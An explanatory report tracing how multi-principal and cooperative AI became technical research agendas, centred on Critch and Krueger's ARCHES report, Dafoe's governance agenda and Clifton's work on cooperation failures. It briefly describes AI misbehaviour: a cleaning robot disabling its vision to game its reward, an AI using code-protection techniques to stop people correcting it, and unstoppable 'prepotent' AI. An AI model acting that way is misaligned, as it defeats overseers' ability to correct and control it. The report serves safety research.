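# How multi-principal and cooperative AI came to be framed as technical research agendas

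## Principals, agents and the two kinds of work

Multi-principal AI research deals with AI systems that serve, or affect, several people or organisations whose interests differ. Cooperative AI, a neighbouring field, aims to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Both overlap with AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and both raise questions usually left to law and politics, such as who gets a say and what makes a promise binding. Between 2020 and 2025, several reports and one research foundation argued that these questions also need technical research. The strength of that argument depends partly on where one draws the line between technical and governance work, and the authors drew it in different places.

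### Principals and agents

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system, the agent, acts. Both terms come from law and economics. In law, a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act for the principal and under its control. Economists adopted the terms because the agent often has its own interests and knows things that the principal does not. For example, a manager may run a company in ways that its shareholders would stop if they could see them. Economists call this the principal–agent problem.

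*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the idea to AI. A designer gives a system a reward function, which scores its behaviour numerically and serves as the contract. Contracts between people have gaps because nobody can write down what should happen in every case, and reward functions have gaps too. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a complete contract would have to match the agent's behaviour to the principal's objectives in every possible state of the world, which nobody can achieve in practice.

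Researchers call an AI system intent-aligned when it tries to do what its own principal wants. This definition is hard to apply when the values of several people matter, because they may disagree. The 2018 paper lists these people as the designer, the user and others whom the agent's behaviour affects.

### Many agents, many principals

Multi-agent problems arise because several AI systems interact, whether they serve one principal or many, while multi-principal problems arise because the principals' interests differ. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

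A firm that runs a thousand agents may find two of its purchasing agents bidding against each other for the same stock, or its delivery robots blocking each other in a corridor. These multi-agent problems may be expensive, but the firm has one set of preferences for judging outcomes and one management that can order a fix. A hospital whose surgeons, nurses and patients all depend on a single scheduling system has a different problem. It lacks a way to weigh one group's claims against another's. Better communication between AI systems would not help, because only one system is involved. Cooperative AI researchers call coordination between a principal and its agent vertical and coordination among principals horizontal, so the hospital's problem is horizontal.

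Treating the firm as one principal is an assumption. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort cases of delegation by whether there are one or several human stakeholders and one or several AI systems. They count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough internally that, for the AI system's purposes, one could model it as a single human. They leave the question of when that condition holds open for research. The condition can fail, for example, when the sales and compliance departments each instruct their own agents and nobody has reconciled the instructions. The firm then has an internal multi-principal problem.

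### Technical work and governance work

One way to separate the two kinds of work is by what they produce. Technical work produces methods, systems, measurements or theorems, while governance work produces rules, institutions and decisions that bind people and organisations, or research on these. For example, a test that estimates how much computing power a company used to train a model is technical work. A treaty clause that obliges companies to submit to the test is governance work, and so is a study of whether states would sign the treaty.

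These are working definitions, and the literature does not agree on them. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts work by subject matter. AI safety covers the technical questions of how people build AI, and AI governance covers the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. A footnote adds that the two can serve as exclusive and exhaustive categories for the work that beneficial AI requires. Yet one of the three parts of the governance agenda, the "technical landscape", includes measuring and forecasting AI progress. Dafoe's scheme therefore classes a measurement of AI progress as governance, although it is technical work if sorted by its product.

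His later definition is broader still. In the slides of a 2019 talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, he defines governance as the processes, including norms, by which people make and implement decisions. By this definition, a laboratory's habit of circulating safety results before a launch is governance, even if nobody issued a rule about it.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) classifies work by its purpose, using "technical AI governance" for technical analysis and tools that support governance, including mechanisms for enforcement and compliance. The computing-power test would count as technical AI governance because of its purpose. The meaning of "safety" has also changed. Dafoe's agenda treated context as a matter of governance, but a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, cited in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), lists "systemic safety", the safety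 of the larger context around a deployed system, among the field's unsolved problems.

Sorting work by product is useful because people who disagree about its purpose can still agree on what somebody made. This method is less suited to things like auction designs, which are theorems on paper and become rules once a government adopts them.

### Two firms

This invented example uses the payoff pattern of a standard game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two firms each have an agent that does exactly what its firm wants. Each firm can hold back, for example by finishing its safety tests before releasing a product, or push ahead. The table gives firm A's payoff first and firm B's second.

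| | B holds back | B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A pushes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by pushing. If B pushes, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pushing. A therefore does better by pushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both push and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Neither agent has malfunctioned, and better intent alignment would change nothing, because each agent is already trying to do what its firm wants.

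This reasoning assumes, as Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) states, that the payoffs already include everything the players care about. Under that assumption, mutual defection (here, both pushing) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. If customers would leave a firm that skipped its tests, the 4 in the table is wrong and the conclusion may be wrong too.

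A regulator could fine a firm 2 for pushing ahead. If B holds back, A then gets 3 by holding back and 4 − 2 = 2 by pushing. If B pushes, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 − 2 = −1 by pushing. A therefore does better by holding back, whatever B does. Any fine above 1 would work, since without the fine a firm gains 1 by pushing in either case.

That calculation assumes that the regulator always knows who pushed. Suppose instead that it has probability *p* of catching a firm that pushed and probability *q* of wrongly fining a firm that held back. For a firm that goes by expected payoffs, a fine of size *F* makes holding back the better choice only if *F*(*p* − *q*) is greater than 1. With a fine of 2, *p* has to exceed *q* by more than one half. If the regulator never fines a firm wrongly but catches only one offence in ten, the fine has to exceed 10. A legislature can raise the fine, but better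 detection requires the technical work of building a way to tell whether a firm finished its tests.

Without the regulator, each firm could instead hand its decision to a computer program that can read the other firm's program. Suppose both firms submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical to it and pushes otherwise. Both programs then hold back, and each firm gets 3. If either firm switches to a different program, the other firm's program pushes, so the firm that switched can get at most 1 instead of 3.

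*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the device to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and also to Rubinstein and Tennenholtz. Tennenholtz named the result a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the larger game of choosing which program to run.

The program is weaker than the fine in one respect, because it only adds a good equilibrium beside the bad one, whereas the fine makes pushing a mistake whatever the other firm does. If B runs a program that always pushes, A can get no more than 1 with any program, so when both firms always push, neither gains by switching alone. The program is also brittle. As Critch points out, an irrelevant edit to one copy, such as an added comment, is enough to stop two copies from cooperating, because the program compares text. One repair is to use programs that try to prove facts about each other's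 behaviour instead, and the 2022 note reports that the different proof-based versions do cooperate with one another.

Even a robust version needs two things that the mathematics assumes. The first is code that the other side can inspect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) bases its account of conditional commitment on such code, because a player can choose "I cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will" once programs can examine their opponents. Real firms keep their code secret, and a firm that published a program would still have to prove that it was running that program. Cryptographers and engineers can help with the proof, but a firm may disclose nothing unless a contract or a regulator requires it to.

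The other is authority. A submitted program is final in the game, but an executive at a real firm can overrule it an hour later. The other side can therefore rely on the program's commitment only if somebody has the power to bind the firm to it and there is recourse when the firm breaks its word. A board can provide the authority and a court can provide the recourse. Both are forms of governance, which improving the program can't replace.

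The table also leaves out everyone except the two firms. When both hold back, the public gains if pushing ahead means releasing an untested product, but loses if it means cutting prices, in which case the same program amounts to a cartel.

### How researchers divided the field before 2020

The best-known technical agenda of the period said almost nothing about cases like this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents in machine learning, which it defines as situations where a human designer had a certain objective in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. This definition involves only one designer and one system. The paper's five research problems follow from asking where the design went wrong, and it illustrates them all with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to save time (side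 effects) or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might throw out something valuable because frequent checks with people are impractical (scalable oversight), put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting (safe exploration), or bring habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

The paper's short item on "multi-agent approaches" comes closer. It observes that the real aim of avoiding side effects is to avoid harming others, so there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. But the main method it discusses, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has one agent working with one human towards that human's goals. Near the end, the paper lists policy among the related topics it supports but leaves to others.

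Critch and Krueger found the same pattern in a wider review of five technical agendas published between 2014 and 2018. They judged that four of them, including *Concrete Problems*, did not directly address AI systems that serve multiple stakeholders. The fifth, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell et al., 2015), touched on multiple stakeholders only in its section on law and ethics research.

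They suggest that other researchers focused on one human and one system because that case is conceptually simpler, and because getting an AI system to do what even a single person wants was still hard in many domains. This is a guess about motives, but a plausible one. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and a standard reinforcement learner maximises a single reward function, which two principals who disagree do not supply.

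The governance agenda covered conflicts between parties. Dafoe, who wrote in the *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that the field was in its infancy, devoted much of his agenda to the politics among firms, governments and other actors. His account of an AI race is a larger version of the two-firm game, in which competitors have strong incentives to give up safety for speed when relative advantage brings large gains. His remedies range from informal norms through treaties to international bodies. The weakest body would set safety standards, a stronger one would verify compliance and authorise sanctions, an even stronger one would enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the technology outright. He thought the right institutions were plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the extreme risks.

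Technical work still had a role, mostly as an aid to agreements. Dafoe expected states to cooperate more readily when compliance was easy to verify and when being cheated would do them little harm. He wrote that AI looked unpromising on both counts, but that there might be "creative technical possibilities" for improving them. He also described a class of "systemic risks" as relatively neglected. These are bad outcomes that emerge from a system of competing and cooperating agents without an accident in any individual system. He raised these risks in his chapter on AI safety, which he had defined as the technical field.

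Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code therefore did not clearly fit either agenda. Amodei and colleagues cite Critch's 2016 paper on them in a single sentence of *Concrete Problems*, among other work connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and describe that work as more philosophical than their own.

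## Multi/multi delegation: Critch and Krueger's 2020 report

Andrew Critch and David Krueger published ARCHES, a technical report setting out 29 research directions, at the end of May 2020. The last direction includes programs that cooperate by reading each other's code. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in preventing human extinction and wanted to begin thinking about the technical problems. They did not argue that AI was likely to cause extinction, and they did not rank the directions by importance.

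Critch explained the purpose of ARCHES in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a podcast interview from the same year. He wanted readers to spend a hundred pages considering the hypothesis that AI could cause extinction and that research could help prevent it, whether they put the chance at 1% or 30%. In his view, the earlier agendas did not require this of readers. Someone who thought the idea ridiculous could still follow *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a paper about robots and vases. He also preferred to call ARCHES a survey, because he did not plan to work on every direction in it. The interviewer then read out the report's acknowledgment that readers may view it as a coarse, very long-term research agenda, and Critch conceded the point.

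### Extinction as the outcome to avoid

Critch and Krueger chose extinction over broader kinds of catastrophe because it is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. That agreement is useful when an AI system affects many people. Critch suggested to the Future of Life Institute that some people would accept a 1% chance of dying to double their lifespan, and others would refuse. They would disagree about which risks from AI are worth taking, and so about which systems count as aligned with human values. Researchers can ask whether a technology would kill everyone without first settling that disagreement. The choice also excludes from the report's scope terrible failures among principals that people would survive, such as a permanent dictatorship that ruled through AI.

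The central term is "prepotent AI". A system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if every member agreed to try. In the interview, Critch imagined an AI system that sells cheap solar panels door to door until nobody needs fossil fuels. The system would transform world politics, but it would not be prepotent, because people could stop it by not answering the door.

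Critch and Krueger name several capabilities that might be enough to make an AI system prepotent. A system might do science and engineering better than all human experts combined, or persuade nations to hand over their resources. It might also copy itself faster than people could respond, much as a virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself. None of these requires superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Prepotent AI also doesn't have to be a single machine. If automated companies could mine, manufacture and trade entirely among themselves, people would lose their economic leverage, and the machine economy as a whole could become unstoppable even though nobody had designed it.

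Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system "misaligned" if humanity could not survive its deployment. They expect most prepotent systems to be misaligned unless people work to make them safe, because humans need a narrow range of temperatures, gases and foods, while machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars. The argument assumes a system picked more or less at random from all possible ones. Developers who cared about survival would not pick at random, but Critch and Krueger say they cannot tell how much care would be enough.

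In one of Critch and Krueger's routes to disaster, no developer is solely responsible. Group A deploys a powerful system that lacks one key ability. Group B then publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, and A's system finds it and becomes prepotent. Each group might have behaved reasonably by its own standards. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he thought the most likely risks were mostly of this uncoordinated kind, and that he did not know how to solve them.

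### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger organise their research directions around delegation, in which people hand tasks or responsibilities to AI systems. They prefer this word to "alignment" because it extends more easily to groups. When several systems serve several people, it is unclear whether "aligned" should mean that each system does what its own principal wants or that the combined result is good. They label the four cases by the number of humans, then the number of AI systems: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi.

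Each kind of delegation calls on three human abilities, which Critch and Krueger illustrate with Alice, a chief executive, and Bob, her employee. Alice has to understand what Bob can do (comprehension), explain what she wants from him (instruction), and be able to cancel his building access or dismiss him if he starts behaving erratically (control). With more people, even comprehension becomes harder to define. Critch wondered in the interview whether a group understands a system once every member does, or only once the members can also hold a productive meeting about it.

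The 29 directions fall into the grid as follows.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single/single** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| **Single/multi** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| **Multi/single** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Multi/multi** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Twenty of the directions involve only one stakeholder, and only four are multi/multi. This balance is surprising, given that Critch and Krueger question whether single/single research is enough. They expected discoveries in the simpler cases to lead to discoveries in the harder ones, which is a reason to include the simpler cases, but the counts also suggest that they had little existing multi/multi work to build on.

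The empty cell is for a single stakeholder who needs to control many systems. Critch and Krueger list problems here but leave the research directions to others. Even if each system can be shut down safely on its own, shutting them all down at once may not be safe, just as a hospital can manage without one sick doctor but not without all its doctors. Shutting down only some of the systems can be even worse, as when air traffic controllers stop work while pilots keep flying.

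In the multi/single directions, Critch and Krueger mostly imagine a committee in charge of one system. The committee may need to discuss a shutdown without the system finding out (direction 21). But a system that fills in the details of the committee's instructions may need a model of how the committee deliberates (direction 22), and Critch and Krueger acknowledge that these aims are in tension.

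Direction 23 is about disagreements over facts and draws on a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. He proved that two people who start from the same probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions must reach the same conclusion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later found a procedure that brings two such people to within a margin ε of each other after they exchange about 1/ε² bits of information, or about 10,000 bits for a margin of 0.01. Neither result helps people who agree on the facts but want different things. For them, one suggestion in direction 24 is that the system could give a weight to its model of each person's preferences. Somebody then has to choose the weights, which are what people dispute at the hospital with the shared scheduling system.

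### From one owner and one system to many of both

The case for multi/multi research starts from what Critch and Krueger call the multiplicity thesis. Suppose a company has a powerful AI system that does what the company wants. Outsiders will want to own or control part of such an influential system. Its creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the question. Either development gives the system several principals. The number of systems will also grow, because the company can make money by selling copies, and rival research groups that have seen what the system can do will have intellectual and commercial reasons to build their own.

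The multiplicity thesis is only that such incentives will probably exist soon after somebody learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system. People can resist incentives, and the first developer might even use its system to prevent anyone else from building another. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that this plan was logically valid but politically and socially crazy, because a group that announces a plan to take over the world, even to save it, will alienate everyone it needs to work with. He may be right about the politics, but the multiplicity thesis depends on this prediction of how people will react.

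If the thesis holds, progress on single/single delegation can do harm as well as good. Critch and Krueger describe a breakthrough that lets several companies release systems, each serving a different customer. Each system's engineers will not have accounted for how all the systems and customers affect one another. Research on single/single delegation would still help later research on multi/multi delegation, but companies would deploy their systems before that later research was ready.

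In the interview, Critch argued more sharply that a company can't ship a powerful system it can't direct, so the technology will leave the laboratory as soon as researchers solve single/single alignment. Alignment researchers had long complained that work on capabilities was using up the time they needed, and he was now making the same complaint about work on alignment. He still thought it reasonable to study single/single delegation first, as a builder might study clay before building a house from it. Other alignment researchers disputed his priorities, which he defended at greater length in posts from 2020 and 2021.

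### Whether institutions would cope

Because a world with many principals and many AI systems might still be safe, Critch and Krueger ask whether technical work on single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi delegation needs to start now. They give an optimistic and a pessimistic answer.

On the optimistic view, people who have nearly prepotent systems under single/single control will coordinate by non-technical means to ensure either that nobody builds prepotent AI or that humanity survives it, so multi/multi solutions can wait. Critch and Krueger offer two precedents. In 1987, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of chlorofluorocarbons, only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy, created and governs internet protocols such as TCP/IP through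 "rough consensus and running code".

Both precedents show that people can coordinate, but both also depended on technical work. Countries could sign the Montreal Protocol because scientists had already worked out what was destroying the ozone layer. The Internet Engineering Task Force is an even weaker example of non-technical coordination, since its members agree on technical standards and test them by running them. An optimist could fairly reply that the technical work in both cases was ordinary science and engineering, and that nobody needed a special theory of cooperation first.

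On the pessimistic view, people will struggle to use powerful single/single systems safely unless someone prepares technical multi/multi solutions in advance. Critch and Krueger cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing traders' use of automated trading systems. AI could widen the range of interactions between algorithms, and the effects could be larger and harder to foresee. They also cite the First World War, in which military and state leaders had not adapted to weapons such as the machine gun and mustard gas, and an unprecedented number of people died.

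These two cases suggest different remedies. The flash crash came from interactions between automated systems, which multi/multi research could study directly. Critch and Krueger describe the wartime failure as one of strategic thinking. Better strategy or diplomacy might have saved more lives than any improvement to the machine gun.

Critch and Krueger add a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly. But if the fastest-growing industries also polluted, they could wreck the environment before anyone reacted, and the upheaval might tempt many groups to seize power by force. Critch and Krueger think the rapid spread of powerful single/single AI could destabilise society in a similar way. The thought experiment is useful because everyone in it could be getting exactly what they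 asked of their own improved minds. It doesn't settle whether institutions would fail, though, since the people who run them would presumably be thinking faster too.

Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view is right. They write that the question is well beyond the scope of their report and that pessimism is most useful when it prevents its own predictions from coming true. They instead offer what they call a value judgement, that it is wise to think in technical detail about the challenges of multi/multi delegation, and about possible solutions, before the world becomes so unstable that it needs those solutions.

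The argument for technical work therefore rests on precaution. The multiplicity thesis gives reasons to expect many parties, but no reason to think they will be unable to manage. By a rough calculation that is not in the report, technical preparation is worthwhile on average when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that institutions would fail without it, *r* is the fraction of those failures it would prevent, *L* is the loss from a failure, and *C* is the value of the resources it requires.

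Optimists and pessimists disagree about *p*, but Critch and Krueger can reasonably leave that disagreement open, because even a small *p* may be enough to justify preparing when *L* is human extinction. They also need *r*, the share of failures that technical preparation would prevent, to be large enough, and neither the multiplicity thesis nor the historical cases provide much evidence about it. Suppose that *p* is 10% and *r* is 1%. Technical preparation then prevents a catastrophe in one future out of a thousand. If spending the same money on training diplomats would prevent 5% of the failures, it would do five times as much good. An optimist could therefore accept the whole precautionary argument for preparing and still spend the money on diplomats. *r* could even be negative, since Critch and Krueger warn that every one of their research directions might have harmful side effects.

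In the interview, Critch gave a further reason for technical work, based on what companies will pay for. Customers buy systems that do what they want, so industry will pay for single/single alignment. Companies also have to make their products robust to changing conditions, and he expected transparency to become profitable within about ten years. He also expected industry to address parts of multi/multi delegation, but to make a profit rather than to prevent extinction.

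He compared the problem to a medical bill that arrives because nobody checked a patient's insurance. The doctor, the administrator and the insurer all contributed to the mistake, but none of them wanted it and no one in particular is at fault. He thought failures between companies, industries or countries would go unfixed in the same way. This argument about neglect gives an additional researcher a stronger reason to work on multi/multi problems than precaution alone does. If thousands of engineers already work on single/single problems and very few on multi/multi ones, one more person working on the latter may well accomplish more.

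Critch also told the Future of Life Institute that if humanity gets through the next 60 years with AI, it will be because people who care about existential risk joined the institutions with power over AI deployment, or because people who already had that power came to care. He said his own research question was what shape the technology needs to have for policymakers to set standards easily. In this role, technical work makes coordination by governments and companies easier but does not replace it, although the pessimistic view can seem to suggest that it does.

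### Developing technology and governance together

Critch and Krueger make this role an explicit aim. Objective 7.1, "facilitating collaborative governance", is to make it easier for diverse stakeholders to oversee powerful AI technologies together, by developing the technology and the governance techniques side by side. They define collaboration as the exchange of reliable information and commitments between stakeholders, and collaborative governance as collaboration in the legal governance of AI.

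Critch and Krueger have in mind systems that might distribute electricity, support global health research under hard-to-negotiate privacy rules, or monitor the environment. Institutions might want to govern such systems together so that each is fairly represented and they can pool what they know. They might also want to give more weight to concerns they all share, such as survival. But collaboration also has drawbacks. If one institution fails, it may bring down others that depend on it, and their operations may interfere with one another in unexpected ways. Institutions can also collude against the public or slip into groupthink. Objective 7.1 is therefore to gain the benefits of collaboration while avoiding kinds that would be unsafe or whose drawbacks would be too great.

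Critch gave the Future of Life Institute the example of Google Docs, where seeing each other's cursors makes it easier for people to share control of a document without any rule about who may edit what. If one person starts deleting a word that another has just written, the writer notices and can wait to see why. Critch hoped that AI systems could have similar features, so that the United States, China and Russia, for example, could negotiate over the settings of a shared cybersecurity system.

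Direction 25 is a simple step towards shared control. A system would run only if every stakeholder agreed, for example by entering a password. If an Alpha Institute worried about a Beta Institute's plans, it might give Beta control over some of its own work in return for similar control over Beta's. Critch and Krueger hope that easier sharing would also reduce the pressure to race, since a group with a say in its rival's system has less reason to build one first. They add that companies which share control might collude, so the arrangement has to respect competition law. Regulators and courts would still have to judge whether an agreement was for safety or formed a cartel, since a password system wouldn't distinguish between them.

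They also hope that shared governance would make everyone more cautious. In Critch's version, one committee member would risk a disaster to cure ageing, and another would risk a disaster for space travel. Neither wants to take the other's risk, so the committee waits until both projects are safer. That result depends on the voting rule. If a third member opposes both projects and approval must be unanimous, neither goes ahead. If a majority is enough, the first two members can vote for each other's projects, and the committee takes both risks, although each of them alone would have taken only one. Engineers could build software for either rule, but choosing between them is a matter of governance.

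Critch and Krueger write that they cannot resolve when collaborative governance works better than independent governance, or exactly how to achieve the kind they want, although they had begun to explore the question at a technical level. They point to studies of organisations that have run dangerous operations safely for long periods, such as nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and suggest that researchers might someday turn the lessons into quantitative principles for AI. "Co-development" therefore calls for engineers and policymakers to work together but doesn't specify who should decide what.

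### Methods and rules in directions 26 to 29

That division of labour is easier to examine in the four multi/multi directions.

Direction 26, "capacity oversight criteria", comes closest to regulation. Its aim is to determine what resources a research group would need to develop prepotent AI, and what resources would be enough. Governments could use the answers to decide which groups must register and submit to audits. Critch and Krueger compare this with American farming regulations that apply only above a certain level of production, land area or fuel storage. They want society to distinguish computing that is obviously safe from computing that calls for self-imposed precautions, outside regulation or a complete ban.

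Critch and Krueger suggest that researchers start looking for the limits in games, rather than by building many prepotent systems and seeing what happens. Researchers could measure how processing speed, memory and parallel computing affect a system's ability to beat people or other programs. Later, they could study when a system that learns faster than its opponent comes to dominate it, and test the answers on models of human thinking. Eventually, a theory might predict which of two systems would dominate without anyone running the contest. It might also support a treaty barring countries from building AI that is prepotent relative to another country.

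The measurements and the theory would be methods, while the registration requirement would be a rule. Research can estimate the minimum computing power a group needs to build prepotent AI and the larger amount that would be sufficient by itself, but someone with authority has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one dangerous project. Auditing every group above the minimum would catch every dangerous project along with many harmless ones. Auditing only the groups above the larger amount would spare the harmless projects but miss any group that needs less to build prepotent AI.

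Governments have since adopted similar thresholds based on the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These thresholds are cruder than those sought in direction 26. They measure only one input to training, and neither has been proven to be a level below which prepotent AI is impossible or above which it is certain.

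Critch and Krueger foresaw that developers might stay just within any published limit, for example by acquiring slightly less computing power than would trigger an audit, much as drivers tend to travel at or near the speed limit. Critch and Krueger advise regulators to set audit criteria on the assumption that many groups will do this. They also warn that publishing what it takes to build prepotent AI could help malicious groups, and that experiments on dominance could select for the systems people want to avoid.

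Direction 27, "social contract learning", is about teaching AI systems to respect the unwritten terms on which people and institutions deal with one another. In the report's example, Alice and Bob work for different companies. On a date, Alice offers Bob a sale that would badly overcharge her employer. Bob may never have read the relevant law, and his company would profit, but he might still refuse because the deal feels wrong.

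Self-driving cars are a practical setting for studying this. When two of them meet, each has to protect its own passenger well enough to keep that passenger as a customer while also respecting the other car, and thousands of them together have to avoid causing traffic jams. Learning such behaviour is a technical problem, but if one manufacturer's cars all learn to give way in a certain way, other drivers have to adapt, and the manufacturer has in effect set a traffic rule that no legislature voted on. The algorithm also can't determine which existing norms should be kept, so a system that learned accurately from a corrupt industry would learn corrupt practices.

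Direction 28, "reimplementation security", aims to stop individual stakeholders from modifying AI systems in ways that would endanger everyone else. Programmers could obfuscate a system's code so that people could use it without understanding how it works, and cloud computing companies could use machine learning to detect intruders. Besides these technical methods, Critch and Krueger want close monitoring of the hardware needed to reverse-engineer a nearly prepotent system, and in many cases restricted access to it. That requires rules about who may buy or use the hardware. The word "unauthorised" also implies that someone must first decide who may give permission. Critch and Krueger worry that an AI system might use these techniques to prevent people from correcting its code.

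Obfuscation is also in tension with direction 29, which uses programs that read each other's code. "Human-compatible equilibria" are economic and social roles in which nobody has much reason to replace a person with an AI system. Critch and Krueger describe a business owner, Alice, who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in search rankings, so she hires one too, first for the layout, then for the headlines and finally for whole posts, which shows that her role as a writer was not in equilibrium. People may similarly lose their roles to AI systems because they are slower or make worse decisions. Others also cannot inspect a person's mind as they can a computer's records, which puts people at a disadvantage wherever trust matters.

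The formal version builds on program equilibrium and involves a human *H*, an AI system *Q* and a program *P* that models how *H* makes decisions. The three form a human-compatible equilibrium if *P* and *Q* are in program equilibrium and *P*'s play against *Q* is an excellent predictor of how *H* would play against *Q*. The first condition makes the relationship between *P* and *Q* stable, and the second extends that stability to *H*.

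Two programs that try to simulate each other can get stuck in a loop, with *P* running *Q*, which runs *P*, until the computer runs out of memory. Critch's proof-based programs avoid this, and Critch and Krueger propose applying the same logic to probabilistic models of people. Early experiments could use these models in place of human players. Later, AI systems might use the models to judge how cooperative the people around them are, so that a highly collaborative machine economy would not exclude people merely because they can't prove they are trustworthy.

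All of this would be technical work that produces theorems and models. But the guarantee is only as good as *P*, and a stable role is not necessarily a good one, since a person could be irreplaceable and badly paid. Critch and Krueger also mention a trivial game in which the other side checks whether a player is human and pays only if the answer is yes. Nobody would replace a person in that game, and they ask whether it is the only kind in which people are irreplaceable in practice. If it is, people will keep their roles only where a law or custom reserves those roles for them, though engineers could still build the check.

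## The dispute over whether aligned AI would leave cooperation problems for technical research

Critch and Krueger declined to predict whether institutions would cope once AI systems did what their principals wanted. Researchers argued about this mostly between 2020 and 2022, in a research agenda and in several long forum posts and their comments. Some thought that faithful AI assistants could help people bargain and draft laws, and could do any technical research still needed. If they are right, multi-principal problems call for governance, or can wait until researchers have solved intent alignment. Others thought that capable and faithful assistants could still lead their principals into disaster.

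### How capable parties can end up fighting

Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that works to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI. It appeared four months before ARCHES and deals with "cooperation failures" between parties that have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These failures include war, coercion and long-running versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They do not require AI systems with goals of their own, because people using narrow but powerful tools could fail in the same ways.

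Clifton proposes both technical and governance interventions. He wants technical research on programs that read each other's code and on bargaining strategies that avoid destructive conflict. On governance, he asks which distributions of power among states and laboratories are safest, and which policies would help AI systems become transparent to one another. One of his open questions is whether and how the theoretical research would translate into governance.

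It is not obvious why capable parties would fight, since war destroys value and there should be some settlement that both sides prefer. Clifton starts from three explanations for war between rational parties that the political scientist James Fearon defended in 1995: the parties cannot commit to a settlement, they have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over.

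Clifton uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, to which this report adds numbers. Countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses worth 15. A therefore expects 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. Any division that gives A between 45 and 75 leaves both at least as well off as war. If they cannot divide the territory, they can run a war simulator that both trust and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. A then expects 60 and B expects 40.

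The simulator works only if the loser honours the result. If B loses the simulation, it gets nothing, while a real war would still be worth 25 to it. B therefore needs a way to commit to the result beforehand, which brings back the commitment problem. Clifton concludes that commitment and private information are the more plausible causes of war.

Private information can leave two countries with no settlement that both would accept. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting over it. A has secretly developed a weapon and puts its chance of winning at 0.8. B doesn't know about the weapon and puts A's chance at 0.4, and so its own at 0.6. A will not accept less than 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65, and B will not accept less than 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45. These demands add up to 110, which is more than the 100 available. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then find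 a defence against it. If A only claimed to have a weapon, B would have little reason to believe it, because a weak country would also gain by making that claim.

Parties can also commit themselves too early. In the earlier case, both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6. If A announces first that it will fight unless it gets 70, B does better to accept the remaining 30 than to fight. If B announces first that it will fight unless it gets 50, A does better to accept 50. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. If both commit at the same moment, their demands add up to 120, more than the 100 available, and they go to war.

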